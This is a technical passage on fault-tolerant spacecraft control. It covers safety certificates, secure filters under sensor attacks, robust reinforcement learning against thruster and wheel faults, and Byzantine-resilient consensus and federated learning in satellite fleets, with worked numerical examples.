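A certificate for one measurement covers only one decision. In the two-neuron example, it shows that the command at a reading of 2 degrees is nearly right. False measurements could still push the satellite slightly the wrong way at every step. Without correction, a steady unwanted rotation of 0.01 degrees per second turns the satellite 0.6 degrees in a minute and 36 degrees in an hour.

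To cover the whole flight, the limit must hold in every state that the satellite can reach, and a stability proof has to show that feedback keeps the accumulated error small. For the scalar satellite, the earlier proof already allows for this. A measurement error of up to 0.1 degrees raises the limit on the final error from 0.1 to 0.2 degrees, if the command changes by no more than the true 0.01 degrees per second. With the interval bound of 0.05, the same proof gives only

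(0.01 + 0.05)/0.1 = 0.6 degrees

A loose certificate thus weakens the guarantee for the flight, even if the network behaves just as well.

The same calculation can cover a sensor with arbitrarily false readings. If the software uses the middle reading from three star trackers, and each working tracker is accurate to 0.1 degrees, the limit of 0.2 degrees still holds when one tracker is arbitrarily wrong. Using the middle reading keeps the error in the network's input small enough for the certificate to cover, however large the faulty tracker's error is.

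Certificates that hold only with some probability are harder to extend over many steps, because the risk adds up with each step, as it did for s-FEAST. If a controller makes one decision a second and each is certified with 99.9 per cent confidence, the probability that every certificate in an hour is correct is less than 3 per cent, assuming errors are independent. Raising that probability to 99.9 per cent would require each certificate's chance of error to be about 3,600 times smaller.

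A safety filter can use the error bound directly and ignore the network. The earlier docking filter subtracted 5 metres from the measured distance because the sensor could be wrong by that much. But when too many sensors may be giving false readings, the software cannot narrow the state down to a single estimate with a small error. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) considers every state that could explain the data and gives conditions under which a linear system can still stay safe. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) extends the method for reconstructing these states to sensors with bounded noise and adds a robust filter that accounts for every possible state.

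Suppose a docking craft has two range sensors, one of which may be false. One reads 50 metres and the other 40. Two sensors are too few to determine the distance, but the filter can use the smaller reading to set a speed limit of 0.89 metres per second, which is safe at either distance. Always using the smallest reading prevents a collision as long as at least one sensor is correct. If up to s sensors may be false, this method needs only s + 1 sensors, while determining the distance needs 2s + 1. An attacker who controls one sensor can still prevent docking by always reporting 1 metre.

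This works because braking is safe at either distance. In other situations, the possible states require opposite commands. If one star tracker places the Sun 5 degrees to the left of a sensitive camera's forbidden cone and the other places it 5 degrees to the right, turning either way could bring the Sun into view. The satellite can hold still for a while, but if an outside torque is already turning it, the filter may have no command that is safe in both cases. The satellite then needs a third sensor or a camera shutter that can close without an estimate of the Sun's position.

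## Training policies to cope with faults and opponents

The estimators, filters and allocation steps described so far do not change the network's weights. Engineers can also prepare the network by simulating damage to the spacecraft during training. The trained policy's strengths then depend on which damage they simulate and how they score its performance.

### What each method optimizes

Let m be one version of the simulated spacecraft, with its mass, delays and faults, and let R(π, m) be the total reward that policy π collects when it flies that version. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes R for a single m. The methods for faults and opponents maximize something else:

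| Method | Objective | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | max over π of E[R(π, m)], m drawn from p | best average over sampled conditions |
| Robust reinforcement learning | max over π of min over m in M of R(π, m) | best result in the worst listed condition |
| Adversarial training | max over π of min over ν of R(π, ν) | best result against the worst opponent ν |

In domain randomization, the simulator draws a new m before each flight, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the average reward. InnoCube's team used a mild form, varying the satellite's inertia by 15 per cent. To include faults, designers have the simulator also draw an actuator's effectiveness η and bias c.

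Robust reinforcement learning trains a policy against the worst m in the set M, and has to find the worst m again whenever the policy changes. If M contains only five faults, training can simulate a flight with each one and update the policy using the worst flight. Simulating every fault is impractical when M contains millions, so training has to rely on a search that may miss the worst one.

In adversarial training, a second network searches for harmful disturbances. This opponent applies a torque or drives a faulty actuator, and earns reward whenever the policy loses reward. The two networks take turns learning. The opponent can react to the craft's motion from moment to moment, as in H-infinity control. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) uses "adversarial training" more broadly, for any method that finds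 unsafe behaviour in a policy and trains the policy on those cases.

### Two policies and three faults

The docking craft from the earlier sections shows how the objectives can lead to different policies. It is 50 metres from the port. Its brakes work at full strength in 90 per cent of flights, 75 per cent strength in 8 per cent and half strength in 2 per cent. A fast policy closes at 1 m/s and needs full braking to stop in time, while a careful one closes at 0.71 m/s and needs only half that braking. The penalty for each flight is one point per second, plus 300 points for each metre per second of impact speed.

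| Brakes | Share of flights | Cost of fast policy | Cost of careful policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full strength | 90% | 100 | 141 |
| 75 per cent | 8% | 217 (hits port at 0.5 m/s) | 141 |
| 50 per cent | 2% | 271 (hits port at 0.71 m/s) | 141 |
| **Average** | | **113** | **141** |
| **Worst case** | | **271** | **141** |

Domain randomization selects the fast policy, even though that policy hits the port in one flight out of ten, while robust training selects the careful one. A designer who still optimizes the average but samples the three cases equally often also gets the careful policy, because the fast policy's average loss is then 196. Raising the collision penalty above about 830 has the same effect.

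The worst-case objective also has a drawback, which is that it slows every flight. A craft that must stop safely with brakes at a tenth of their strength has to close at 0.32 m/s and needs 316 seconds, even when its brakes are healthy. The cost function used here would not even lead to that policy, because with such weak brakes it assigns a lower cost, 229, to closing at 0.4 m/s and hitting the port at 0.24 m/s. A reward penalizes collisions but doesn't forbid them, whichever objective the designer chooses.

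### Memory and privileged information

A policy that could tell the three cases apart would not have to compromise. It would need memory, because a single reading of position and speed looks the same on a healthy craft and a damaged one. Designers can give it the last few measurements and commands, or use a recurrent network, which carries some numbers forward from each step to the next. *Intelligent Control of Spacecraft Reaction Wheel Attitude Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (El-Dalahmeh, Jabbarpour and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work on removing space debris in which a policy adapted in this way to captured masses from 10 to 1,000 kilograms, though it was unstable at the extremes.

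Privileged training uses the true fault, which is always available in simulation, without needing it in flight. One approach, developed for walking robots, first trains a policy that receives the hidden quantities as inputs, then trains a second network to reconstruct those inputs from recent motion. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (Castan and Olivarez-Mendez, 2026) uses the fault information differently.

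Their training algorithm, like many others, uses two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic predicts how much reward will follow from the present state. The algorithm strengthens commands that earned more than the critic predicted. Suppose healthy craft usually earn 100 points and damaged ones 40, and half the simulated craft are damaged. A critic without information about the fault predicts 70 for both. A good manoeuvre that earns 50 on a damaged craft then counts as 20 below expectation, while a poor one that earns 90 on a healthy craft counts as 20 above. These errors average out over enough flights, but until then they hide much of what the actor should learn. A critic that receives the fault as an input predicts 40 and 100 instead, so the good manoeuvre counts as 10 above expectation and the poor one as 10 below. Only the actor is used in flight, so the spacecraft doesn't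 need this fault information.

Castan and Olivarez-Mendez tested this in simulation on a floating platform that moves in two dimensions, with eight thrusters and one reaction wheel. The platform starts within 3 metres of a goal and succeeds if it stays within 5 centimetres of the goal for 50 consecutive steps. Each faulty thruster is weak, dead or stuck partly open for the whole flight. Training lasts about 500 million steps, and the maximum number of faulty thrusters rises from zero to four over the first 50 million. The table gives the success rates with four faulty thrusters, from 5,120 test flights per condition.

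| Policy | Faults from the start | Faults during the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the true fault in flight | 82.4% | 75.5% |
| Memory, critic sees the fault | 70.2% | 64.7% |
| No memory, critic sees the fault | 66.4% | 61.0% |
| Memory, ordinary critic (best of four) | 4.0% | not reported |
| No memory, ordinary critic | 4.8% | 6.8% |

Memory adds less than 4 percentage points. The policy without it receives only the platform's present position, orientation and motion, so it has almost no way to infer a fault. It must have learned responses that work tolerably well whichever thrusters fail. In the terms used earlier, it is a passive fault-tolerant controller. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez also conclude that their best policy, which has memory, doesn't work by estimating the fault in flight.

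The low scores at the bottom of the table are harder to interpret. The paper is inconsistent about whether the 4.8 per cent policy ever trained with faults. The four recurrent policies with an ordinary critic did train with faults, yet they reached a surprisingly low 4.0 per cent at most, with large differences between training runs. Ordinary domain randomization may be this weak here, or these baselines may have trained badly. The result needs repeating against carefully tuned baselines.

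Fault information helps more when thrusters are dead than when they are weak. With four weak thrusters, the best policy without fault information succeeded in 96.2 per cent of flights, compared with 98.8 per cent for the policy that had it. With four dead thrusters, the figures were 52.2 and 80.1 per cent. Some of these flights may be impossible for any controller, since half the thrusters are gone. The study doesn't calculate how many, although the methods for hostile actuators could be adapted to do so.

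### Two studies of attitude control

El-Dalahmeh and colleagues study a small satellite in the spacecraft simulator Basilisk. The satellite has four reaction wheels arranged in a pyramid, and one stops responding 3,000 seconds into an 8,000-second simulation. Their method, TD3-HD, extends the standard algorithm TD3 in two ways. It treats a failed flight as a successful attempt to reach wherever the satellite ended up, so failures also provide useful examples. It also limits, separately for each wheel, how far an update can change the commands.

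They compared TD3-HD with a spring-and-damper controller and with three standard learning algorithms, PPO, A2C and TD3. In their plots, the spring-and-damper controller oscillates after the fault, while all the learned policies recover and TD3-HD has the smallest errors and smoothest torques. They give no table of errors and test only one fault, occurring at one time.

The comparison with the simple controller isn't fair, because only TD3-HD sets the failed wheel's weight to zero, shares its work among the other wheels and can switch on a backup. This is control allocation, which can be added to any controller, and wheels arranged in a pyramid can still produce torque about every axis after one fails. A simple controller with allocation might therefore have recovered too. Allocation also requires knowing which wheel has failed, and the published algorithm has no step for identifying it. Unequal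 comparisons are common in this field. When Hamilton and colleagues repeated earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning on equal terms, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

Zhang, Peng and Bai (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Satellite Attitude Control Under Unknown Perturbations*, simulated CAPSTONE, a satellite of about 25 kilograms that must point its antenna within 10 degrees of a target. They trained a policy with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that encourages exploration by also rewarding varied commands. They then trained a second policy to imitate the first, rewarding it for commands that a third network could not distinguish from the first policy's. The table gives the share of time on target, averaged over six starting states.

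| Simulated fault | Original policy | Imitating policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 93% |
| No torque about x | 35% | 26% |
| No torque about y | 99% | 93% |
| No torque about z | 87% | 60% |
| Noisy torque and misaligned attitude sensor | 98% | 96% |

The imitating policy learned faster but pointed less reliably. Zhang and colleagues describe the faults as unknown to the policy, but they trained a separate policy for each fault, in a simulator that always contained it. A satellite using these policies would need a detector to choose among them. The results show that training can find a good controller for most of these faults, but they don't show that one policy can handle them all.

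The policies coped with random gyroscope noise of 0.1 degrees per second but failed when the gyroscope had a constant error, typically of the same size. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training included too few different errors. Yet a simple spring-and-damper controller with its gains in the same ratio as InnoCube's would settle only about 0.7 degrees off target despite the constant error, because the attitude readings in their simulation remain correct.

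Both studies tested only in simulation, as did Castan and Olivarez-Mendez. The nearest hardware result they cite concerns underwater robots. A learned controller brought robots of three different designs to the surface without identifying their faults, and succeeded in 85.7 per cent of real trials.

### What the scores prove

With one faulty thruster, every policy whose critic received information about the fault had a success rate of 100 per cent. If all 5,120 flights succeeded, the chance of failure is below 0.06 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That bound applies only to faults drawn from the simulator's distribution. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez made every level of thrust loss equally likely and kept the loss constant during each flight, except in tests where the fault began partway through. A real valve might stick only when cold, or open and close at random, and the bound doesn't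 cover such faults.

Adversarial training, in which an opponent chooses the disturbance, may not solve this problem, because the score measures only how the policy does against the opponent that training produced, which may be weak. Suppose a trained policy acts like InnoCube's spring, but with damping reduced to a tenth of the amount needed to prevent overshoot. An opponent with 20 micronewton-metres of torque that has learned only to push steadily moves the satellite at most 0.99 degrees off target, so the satellite appears to meet a one-degree requirement. If the opponent instead reverses its push in time with the satellite's swings, a strategy the training scores don't reflect, the error grows to about 3.6 degrees.

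Castan and Olivarez-Mendez varied the severity of a fault from none to total, the same range used in training. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how a policy would cope with five faulty thrusters or a thruster that pushes in the wrong direction, and neural networks tend to do badly outside the conditions they trained in.

### What a detector cannot list

One argument for trained policies is that methods like s-FEAST are also incomplete. They run a separate filter for each fault on a list, and the list can't cover every combination. Eight thrusters with three types of fault and up to four faults at once give 7,459 combinations, or about 14 million if weak and stuck thrusters each have ten levels of severity. Training can sample from all of these combinations, and the policy needs no list in flight. It also has no alarm threshold, so it avoids the trade-off between false alarms and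 delay. When faults appeared during the flight, the policy without memory lost only about 5 percentage points.

This is a strong argument for using such policies, but a 70 per cent success rate is not a guarantee. The argument is strongest for the period before a detector has identified the fault, when even an active fault-tolerant design must rely on the controller it already has. Operators also need to know what broke. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez built a version that reports its estimate of the fault, and its success rate with four faults was 11 percentage points lower.

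### A constraint built into the network

Training can also produce a network that is easy to check. Most safe reinforcement learning only discourages violations with a penalty, like the collision penalty above. *POLICEd RL*, by Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, instead restricts the form of the network near the forbidden states.

A network of max(0, ·) neurons, like the two-neuron example earlier, divides the state space into pieces. Within each piece, the command is affine, meaning a linear function of the state plus a constant. The POLICE algorithm adjusts the constants in each layer so that a chosen region, called the buffer, lies inside a single piece. The designer places the buffer directly in front of the limit.

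Suppose InnoCube must never turn faster than 20 degrees per second, and the buffer runs from 18 to 20. If the satellite's motion were affine there too, its acceleration would be largest at one end of the buffer, so checking both ends would be enough. Real motion differs from the best affine model by up to some ε, so the theorem requires the rate to fall by at least 2ε per second at each end. This allows for an error of ε at the ends and another ε in between.

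Suppose ε is 0.1 degrees per second squared. A policy that slows the satellite by 0.5 at one end and 1.5 at the other passes, since both exceed 0.2. With the wheel at half strength, these figures fall to 0.25 and 0.75, and the policy still passes. At one-third strength, it fails because the smaller figure falls to 0.17. Engineers can repeat the check for every fault on a list because it requires only the simulator, not its equations.

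A limit on distance is harder to enforce, because a thruster can't change the distance at once. In *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems* (2024), Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr handle this with a buffer in both distance and speed. The permitted closing speed v falls in proportion to the distance r, as v ≤ β·r, and at every corner of the buffer the policy must satisfy

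v' ≤ −β·v − 2ε

For the docking craft, with braking of 0.01 m/s², a buffer that begins at 50 metres and an ε of 0.001 m/s², the theorem can apply only if the craft enters the buffer at 0.63 m/s or slower. The curved braking limit allows 1 m/s at that distance. The theorem's limit is lower partly because the buffer needs straight edges, so that it has corners to check, and partly because of the margin for ε.

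Bouvier and colleagues tested the method on a simulated space shuttle landing from 500 feet, comparing the constrained policy with an ordinary one trained with PPO. Flights under the constrained policy that entered the buffer slowed to a vertical speed of about 6 feet per second, at which landing is feasible, while under the ordinary policy the shuttle hit the ground faster than that.

This proof applies to a learned policy only if the policy meets the requirement at the corners. Training encourages this but doesn't ensure it, so engineers have to check it afterwards. The theorem also assumes motion without random disturbances and needs an ε at least as large as the true one. Bouvier and colleagues estimate ε from sampled states, and the samples could miss a region where the motion is less regular. The algorithm creates only one affine region, so extending the method to several constraints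 remains future work.

Other researchers accept a small chance of violation in exchange for fewer restrictions on the network. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends an algorithm that satisfies a constraint with high probability throughout learning. The constraint can be a limit on the probability of failure over a whole flight. The resulting policies moved from simulation to humanoid and flying robots without further training. But the guarantee applies only to the environment in which the policy learns, so it doesn't cover differences between a simulator and the real robot.

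### Training with the filter switched on

The most direct way to combine training with a guarantee is to train the policy with the safety filter it will use in flight. Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017) did this with OptLayer, which replaces each unsafe command with the closest allowed one. They wanted robots to learn by trial and error without damaging themselves or their surroundings. Spacecraft policies learn in simulators, where a crash does no damage, so the main benefit for them is that the same filter applies in training and in flight.

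The policy depends on the filter, as AFRL's researchers found, because of how the algorithm assigns credit. If the policy commands full thrust towards the port and the filter brakes instead, the craft stops safely and the policy receives the reward. It would have received the same reward for commanding the braking itself, so the reward gives it no incentive to learn to brake.

Hamilton and colleagues studied this dependence with 880 trained policies. They compared four types of filter with no filter, and varied whether the policy paid a penalty for unsafe commands and whether it learned from the corrected command. They trained policies with PPO and soft actor-critic, using ten random seeds for each setting, then tested each policy 100 times with the filter on and off. They conclude that training with a filter "always runs the risk of forming dependence". Filters that switch to a backup controller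 at a precomputed boundary interfered least with learning, and PPO benefited more from a filter than soft actor-critic did. They stress that a well-designed reward is still essential.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) presents the same effect more favourably. It studies policies that choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one, for a simulated pendulum, cart-pole and quadrotor. Without the filter and its penalty, the efficiency measure fell by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84, and the cart-pole and quadrotor strayed much further from their targets. The paper concludes that the filter provides a minimum level of safety that the policy can exploit. A policy that does so performs better but may fail if the filter fails.

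Whether a policy's reliance on the filter matters depends on what can disable the filter. A false range reading can cause errors in both at once, and a policy that relies on the filter then cannot compensate for its failure. Designers can measure this reliance before launch by comparing the policy's scores with and without the filter. If the difference is large, they should treat the loss of the filter as a fault in its own right and provide a backup that needs neither the filter nor the policy.

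## Agreement in a fleet with faulty members

In a fleet, each spacecraft also acts on what the others report, so a fault in one can spread to all of them. Satellites flying in formation need a common clock to time their manoeuvres, a common reference orbit to keep their places, and often a common estimate of another object's position.

A ground station could supply these values, but contact is intermittent and an opponent can jam it. The satellites can instead compute them by exchanging estimates over radio or laser links. Holzinger and McMahon proved in *Decentralized Mean Orbit-Element Formation Guidance, Navigation, and Control* that a formation can agree on its own centre this way, even over random links with delays. According to *Starling Swarm Flight Results*, NASA's four Starling satellites agreed among themselves in orbit on how to observe the ionosphere.

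### Averaging with neighbours

Suppose five satellites, each linked to all the others, track a piece of debris. They estimate its distance from a common reference point at 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 kilometres. In each round, every satellite replaces its estimate with the average of its own and its neighbours' estimates. After one round, all five hold 12. With fewer links, the estimates take more rounds to converge, but they still do as long as two-way links connect the whole fleet, directly or through other members.

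Now the fifth satellite reports 100 in every round, whatever it receives. The other four average 10, 11, 12, 13 and 100, and all adopt 29.2. In each later round they close a fifth of the remaining gap to 100, so they hold 43.4 after the second round and about 99 after the twentieth. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) point out in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* that one member can bring all the others to any value by holding that value constant. Adding honest satellites slows the drift but doesn't change the final value. The same thing can happen without an attacker if a satellite's computer crashes and its transmitter keeps repeating the last message.

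A silent satellite does less harm, because its neighbours average without it and the fleet loses only its links. Losing those links can still split a network that has few of them. If the satellites in one orbit communicate only with those directly ahead and behind, they form a ring. One silent member turns the ring into a chain, and a second can cut the chain in two.

LeBlanc and colleagues call a member "malicious" if it sends the same false value to everyone, whether or not anybody intended it. A Byzantine member can also send different values to different neighbours. Radio broadcasts largely prevent this because all neighbours receive the same signal, but separate laser links allow it.

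### Discarding the extremes

One defence is to identify the faulty member and cut it off. Liao, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks*, consider this impractical in large fleets because each member would have to process too much information. The alternative needs no diagnosis. LeBlanc and colleagues call it the weighted mean-subsequence-reduced algorithm, or W-MSR. The designer chooses a number F, the most faulty neighbours that any honest member should have to withstand. In each round, every honest member then does the following:

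1. It collects its neighbours' values.
2. Among the values above its own, it discards the F largest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the smallest values below its own.
3. It averages its own value with those that remain.

With F = 1, the first round for the satellites holding 10, 11, 12 and 13 and the false 100 looks like this:

| Own value | Discards | Averages | New value |
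|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10, 11, 12, 13 | 11.5 |
| 11 | 10 and 100 | 11, 12, 13 | 12 |
| 12 | 10 and 100 | 11, 12, 13 | 12 |
| 13 | 10 and 100 | 11, 12, 13 | 12 |

In the next round, the satellite at 11.5 moves to 11.875 and the others stay at 12. Its distance from 12 shrinks to a quarter each round, so the honest satellites settle at 12, and the false 100 never enters any average.

The rule keeps every honest member's value between the lowest and highest honest starting values, here 10 and 13. A member retains a false value above its own only if it has discarded F others at least as large. At most F neighbours are faulty, and one of them sent the retained value, so at least one discarded value came from an honest neighbour. The retained value therefore can't exceed the highest honest value. By the same argument, a retained false value below the member's own can't be less than the lowest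 honest value.

The agreed value can still differ from the average of the honest values, which was 11.5. According to *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022), no resilient algorithm can guarantee that average. The faulty satellite still influences the result. If it had reported 0 instead of 100, the others would have settled at 11. In a 14-member network that LeBlanc and colleagues simulated, the member with the most links could steer the others to any value within the honest range by starting at that value and never changing it.

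The guarantee also does not ensure that the agreed distance is accurate. If the debris is 10 kilometres away, one satellite was right at the start and the agreed value is wrong by 2 kilometres. If all the honest satellites share a calibration error, the true distance may lie outside the range of their measurements. This may not matter for a shared clock, because any common time within the range is often good enough. But to avoid debris, the fleet needs an estimator that compares each report with a model of the debris's motion. Mitra, Richards and colleagues study this harder problem, with Byzantine members and lost links, in *Resilient Distributed State Estimation with Mobile Agents*.

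Positions are harder to agree on than single numbers because they have several coordinates. Suppose some honest satellites place a target at (0, 0) and others at (10, 10), in kilometres. Filtering each coordinate separately could give (0, 10). Each coordinate is within the range of honest values, but the point is about 7 kilometres from the line between the two estimates. Some methods keep the result between the honest points, but *Resilient Multi-Dimensional Consensus in Adversarial Environment* (2020) criticizes earlier ones for lacking an efficient way to compute it.

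### How many links the rule needs

Whether honest members reach agreement depends on the pattern of links. LeBlanc and colleagues describe this pattern with a network property called robustness, which is unrelated to the robustness of a controller. A network is *r-robust* if, for any two separate, non-empty groups of members, at least one group contains a member with at least r neighbours outside that group.

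If each honest member has at most F faulty neighbours and the network is (2F + 1)-robust, W-MSR provably brings the honest members to agreement.

To see why, suppose that the honest values stop converging, with some members stuck at the highest value and others at the lowest. By the definition, a member of one group, say the highest, has 2F + 1 neighbours outside it. At most F of these are faulty, so at least F + 1 are honest and hold lower values. The member discards at most F lower values, so at least one honest lower value enters its average and lowers it. The groups therefore can't stay stuck, and repeating the argument empties one of them. LeBlanc and colleagues also construct 2F-robust networks in which agreement fails, so 2F-robustness is not enough in general.

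Five fully connected satellites are 3-robust because the smaller of any two separate groups has at most two members, each with at least three neighbours outside the group. The theorem therefore covers one faulty satellite (F = 1) in a fleet of five. It requires at least 4F + 1 members, so a fleet with two faulty satellites needs at least nine in total.

When everybody is linked to everybody, sharper theorems in the same paper reduce these numbers, and the type of fault makes a difference:

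| Fully connected fleet running W-MSR | One faulty member | Two faulty members |
|---|---|---|
| Same false value to all | 3 satellites | 5 satellites |
| Different values to different neighbours | 4 satellites | 7 satellites |
| General (2F + 1)-robust theorem | 5 satellites | 9 satellites |

A Byzantine member can prevent a fleet of three from reaching agreement. If the honest satellites hold 10 and 13, the faulty one can send 9 to the first and 14 to the second. Each honest satellite discards the highest and lowest of its three values, so the first stays at 10 and the second at 13. If the faulty satellite had to send both the same number, at least one honest satellite would move towards the other.

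A network can have many links and still not be robust. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with two groups of four satellites, in which each satellite is linked to the three others in its group and to two in the other group. Suppose no satellite is faulty, one group holds the value 10, the other holds 13, and F is 2. Every satellite then discards the two values from the other group and keeps only values equal to its own, so the groups never agree. With F = 1, the same network reaches agreement even if one member sends a false value to all. Choosing a larger F as a precaution can therefore prevent agreement in a healthy fleet.

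Checking robustness exactly is NP-hard, so *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) uses the smallest number of neighbours any member has as a quicker test. In a fleet of 20, at least one of any two separate groups has ten members or fewer. If every satellite has 12 neighbours, each member of that group has at most nine neighbours inside it and at least three outside. This makes the fleet 3-robust, but 12 links per satellite require a lot of hardware.

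### Four links per satellite

Satellites in large constellations have few links to one another. *OrbitBFT* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models a constellation in which each satellite has at most four. Two stable links connect it to the satellites ahead and behind in its orbital plane, and two changing links connect it to neighbouring planes.

W-MSR can stall on such a grid even with F = 1 and no faults. Suppose there are at least four planes, and the satellites in two adjacent planes hold the value 10 while the rest hold 13. Every satellite at the boundary has exactly one neighbour in the other group and discards that neighbour's value, so the two groups never agree. The grid is only 1-robust, and tolerating one faulty neighbour requires at least 2-robustness.

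The grid's limit comes from using only direct neighbours' values. If members relay messages along several separate paths, F faulty members that broadcast the same value to all cannot prevent agreement as long as removing any 2F members leaves the network connected. A complete grid meets this condition for F = 1. LeBlanc and colleagues note that such methods need more computation and usually require members to know the network's layout, which keeps changing in orbit.

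Yuan and Ishii (2022), in *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication*, combine the two approaches by running W-MSR on values relayed over several hops, which reduces the number of links needed. On the grid, a satellite has four direct neighbours and eight more two links away. Bouis, Clark and Macdonald (2024), in *An autonomous distributed timing signal in-space as alternative to GNSS time synchronisation*, use two-hop data to synchronise satellite clocks without a navigation signal such as GPS. Each satellite filters the times it receives and adjusts a virtual clock in software, not the physical oscillator. The filter has to allow for the possibility that values that arrive through the same relay are all false at once, as with sensors that share a data link.

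The fleet may also not need full agreement. *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* studies a rule in which every member always gives some weight to its own starting value. Suppose that weight is 90 per cent and the other 10 per cent goes to the plain average of all five satellites. The false value of 100 then raises the honest satellites' average only from 11.5 to 13.4, but they never agree, and their values stay spread over 2.7 kilometres. The rule always has an error bound, even on sparse networks where W-MSR gives no guarantee, but the bound grows with the false value.

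### Links that open and close

Satellites in different orbits move in and out of sight of each other, so their network may not have enough links at a given moment. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that W-MSR still reaches agreement if the network is repeatedly (2F + 1)-robust, with a limited gap between those times. When they removed about half the links in nine rounds out of ten in a simulation, W-MSR still reached agreement, but more slowly.

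Saldaña, Prorok and colleagues weaken the requirement further in *Resilient Consensus for Time-Varying Networks of Dynamic Agents*. Each member stores the latest value from every neighbour it has met within a time window and applies the filter to the stored values. The honest members agree if, in every window, the links that were open at any point together form a (2F + 1)-robust network.

In another version of the five-satellite example, each satellite can reach only two others at a time. The links form the ring 1–2–3–4–5 in one half of each orbit and the ring 1–3–5–2–4 in the other. Each ring alone is only 1-robust, but together they link every pair, so the theorem applies to a window that covers both. If satellites 1 to 4 start at 10, 11, 12 and 13 kilometres, satellite 5 always reports 100, and the satellites update once per half-orbit, the honest values stay within 0.15 kilometres of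 one another from the fourth update on.

For these five satellites, with equal weights, the proof guarantees only that the disagreement halves within about 24 million updates, or roughly 2,200 years. An engineer who needs a deadline T has to get it from simulation or from a tighter analysis of the particular fleet.

Stored values also become outdated. If the debris approaches at 1 metre per second, a distance stored for half of a 95-minute orbit is almost 3 kilometres too large. Bouis and colleagues handle the same problem with clock readings by advancing old readings to the present before using them. A longer window collects more links, but it also connects each satellite to more members that may be faulty, and F has to cover all of them.

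When a fleet's geometry leaves some satellites without enough links, others may still be safe. In *Partial Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Graphs* (2025), followers track a value supplied by leaders, and the guarantees cover only followers that have enough links at the time. An operator could let these satellites manoeuvre while the others wait. Flight data suggest that healthy fleets can manage such delays. *Results From NASA’s Distributed Spacecraft Autonomy Project’s Extended Mission on Starling* reports that the satellites repeatedly delivered 10-megabyte files intact across 60-minute link interruptions.

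### Voting on a plan

When satellites can't settle a decision by averaging their plans, they can use a Byzantine fault-tolerant voting protocol, in which a leader proposes a plan and the others vote on it. For example, if half the fleet plans to pass above a piece of debris and half below, averaging the plans would lead to a collision.

These protocols need 3f + 1 members to tolerate f Byzantine ones. In a fleet of four satellites with one faulty, a plan passes when three have signed it. The fleet can't wait for the fourth signature because the faulty satellite might never send one. Any two groups of three overlap in at least two satellites, and at least one of those is honest. An honest satellite never signs two conflicting plans, so two such plans can't both pass.

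Sun and colleagues adapt this to constellations by having the satellites in each orbital plane vote separately over that plane's stable links. The planes' leaders then vote on how to combine the results. If a faulty satellite does not forward messages, they can be routed through a neighbouring plane. In simulations based on the Starlink constellation, this method was faster than the standard protocols and scaled better.

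The speed comes with a stricter assumption about where the faults are. In a fleet of 220 satellites, a single vote could tolerate 73 Byzantine members anywhere. If the fleet is divided into ten planes of 22, each plane tolerates only seven. Eight faulty satellites in one plane exceed the limit even if all the others are healthy. A bad software update or a break-in could easily affect one plane more than the rest. The protocol also assumes that faulty satellites never permanently surround honest ones.

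Voting ensures that all the satellites follow the same plan, but the plan may still be bad. Each satellite should therefore check the plan before signing it, for instance by simulating its own part and confirming that its safety filter would allow every command.

### Training a shared model

Satellites in a fleet can also share what they learn. In federated learning, each satellite trains a copy of a neural network on its own data and sends only the changes to the weights, called an update. A ground station or the satellites average the updates and distribute the result. This saves bandwidth because the raw data stay on board. Most work on federated learning for satellites concerns models for images or communications traffic, but a fleet could train a shared control policy in the same way.

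Elmahallawy and Akbarfam (2025) warn in *Decentralized Trust for Space AI* that satellites may send biased updates and attackers may inject false ones over the links. Plain averaging is as vulnerable here as it was in the debris example. If four satellites propose changing a weight by 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and a faulty fifth proposes −50, the average is −9.2.

Robust aggregation rules replace the average. The trimmed mean discards the F largest and F smallest proposals for each weight, much like W-MSR, and here gives 0.97. The median takes the middle proposal and gives 1.0. Krum, a rule from 2017, compares whole updates and selects the one closest to its nearest neighbours. The usual proofs assume that faulty members are a minority in every round (Krum needs at least 2F + 3 members), that whoever combines the updates is honest, and that the honest members' data are similar enough for their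 updates to cluster.

Orbital geometry can violate the first assumption. *FedOrbit* (2026) describes a constellation in which no orbit is visible to the ground station in about 47 per cent of training rounds, and the least-visited orbit takes part less than a third as often as the most-visited one. Suppose a fleet of 20 has four faulty members, and five satellites picked at random take part in each round. The faulty ones then form a majority in 3.2 per cent of rounds, and in those rounds they can set the weights to anything. Over 100 rounds, the chance of at least one such round is 96 per cent. The risk is higher if the faulty satellites share an orbit and so tend to be visible together.

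Even successful aggregation proves little about how the merged control policy will behave. For example, a tiny network might command a turning rate of −w1·w2·x for a pointing error x. If one honest satellite has learned the weights 1 and 0.1, and another has learned 0.1 and 1, both respond with −0.1x. Averaging gives 0.55 for both weights and a response of about −0.30x, three times as strong, although each weight lies within the range of the honest satellites' weights. Satellites that start each round from the same weights rarely end up this far apart. However, a certificate for the old network does not cover the updated one, so engineers have to verify the merged network after each update or run it behind a safety filter.

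### When honest members look faulty

The assumption of similar data fails in orbit because, as *FedOrbit* explains, satellites in different orbits pass over different regions and see different mixtures of land, sea and ice. Suppose four satellites that mostly see farmland propose changes near 1.0 and one that mostly sees polar ice proposes −4. A trimmed mean or median discards the −4, and the shared model never learns to recognize ice.

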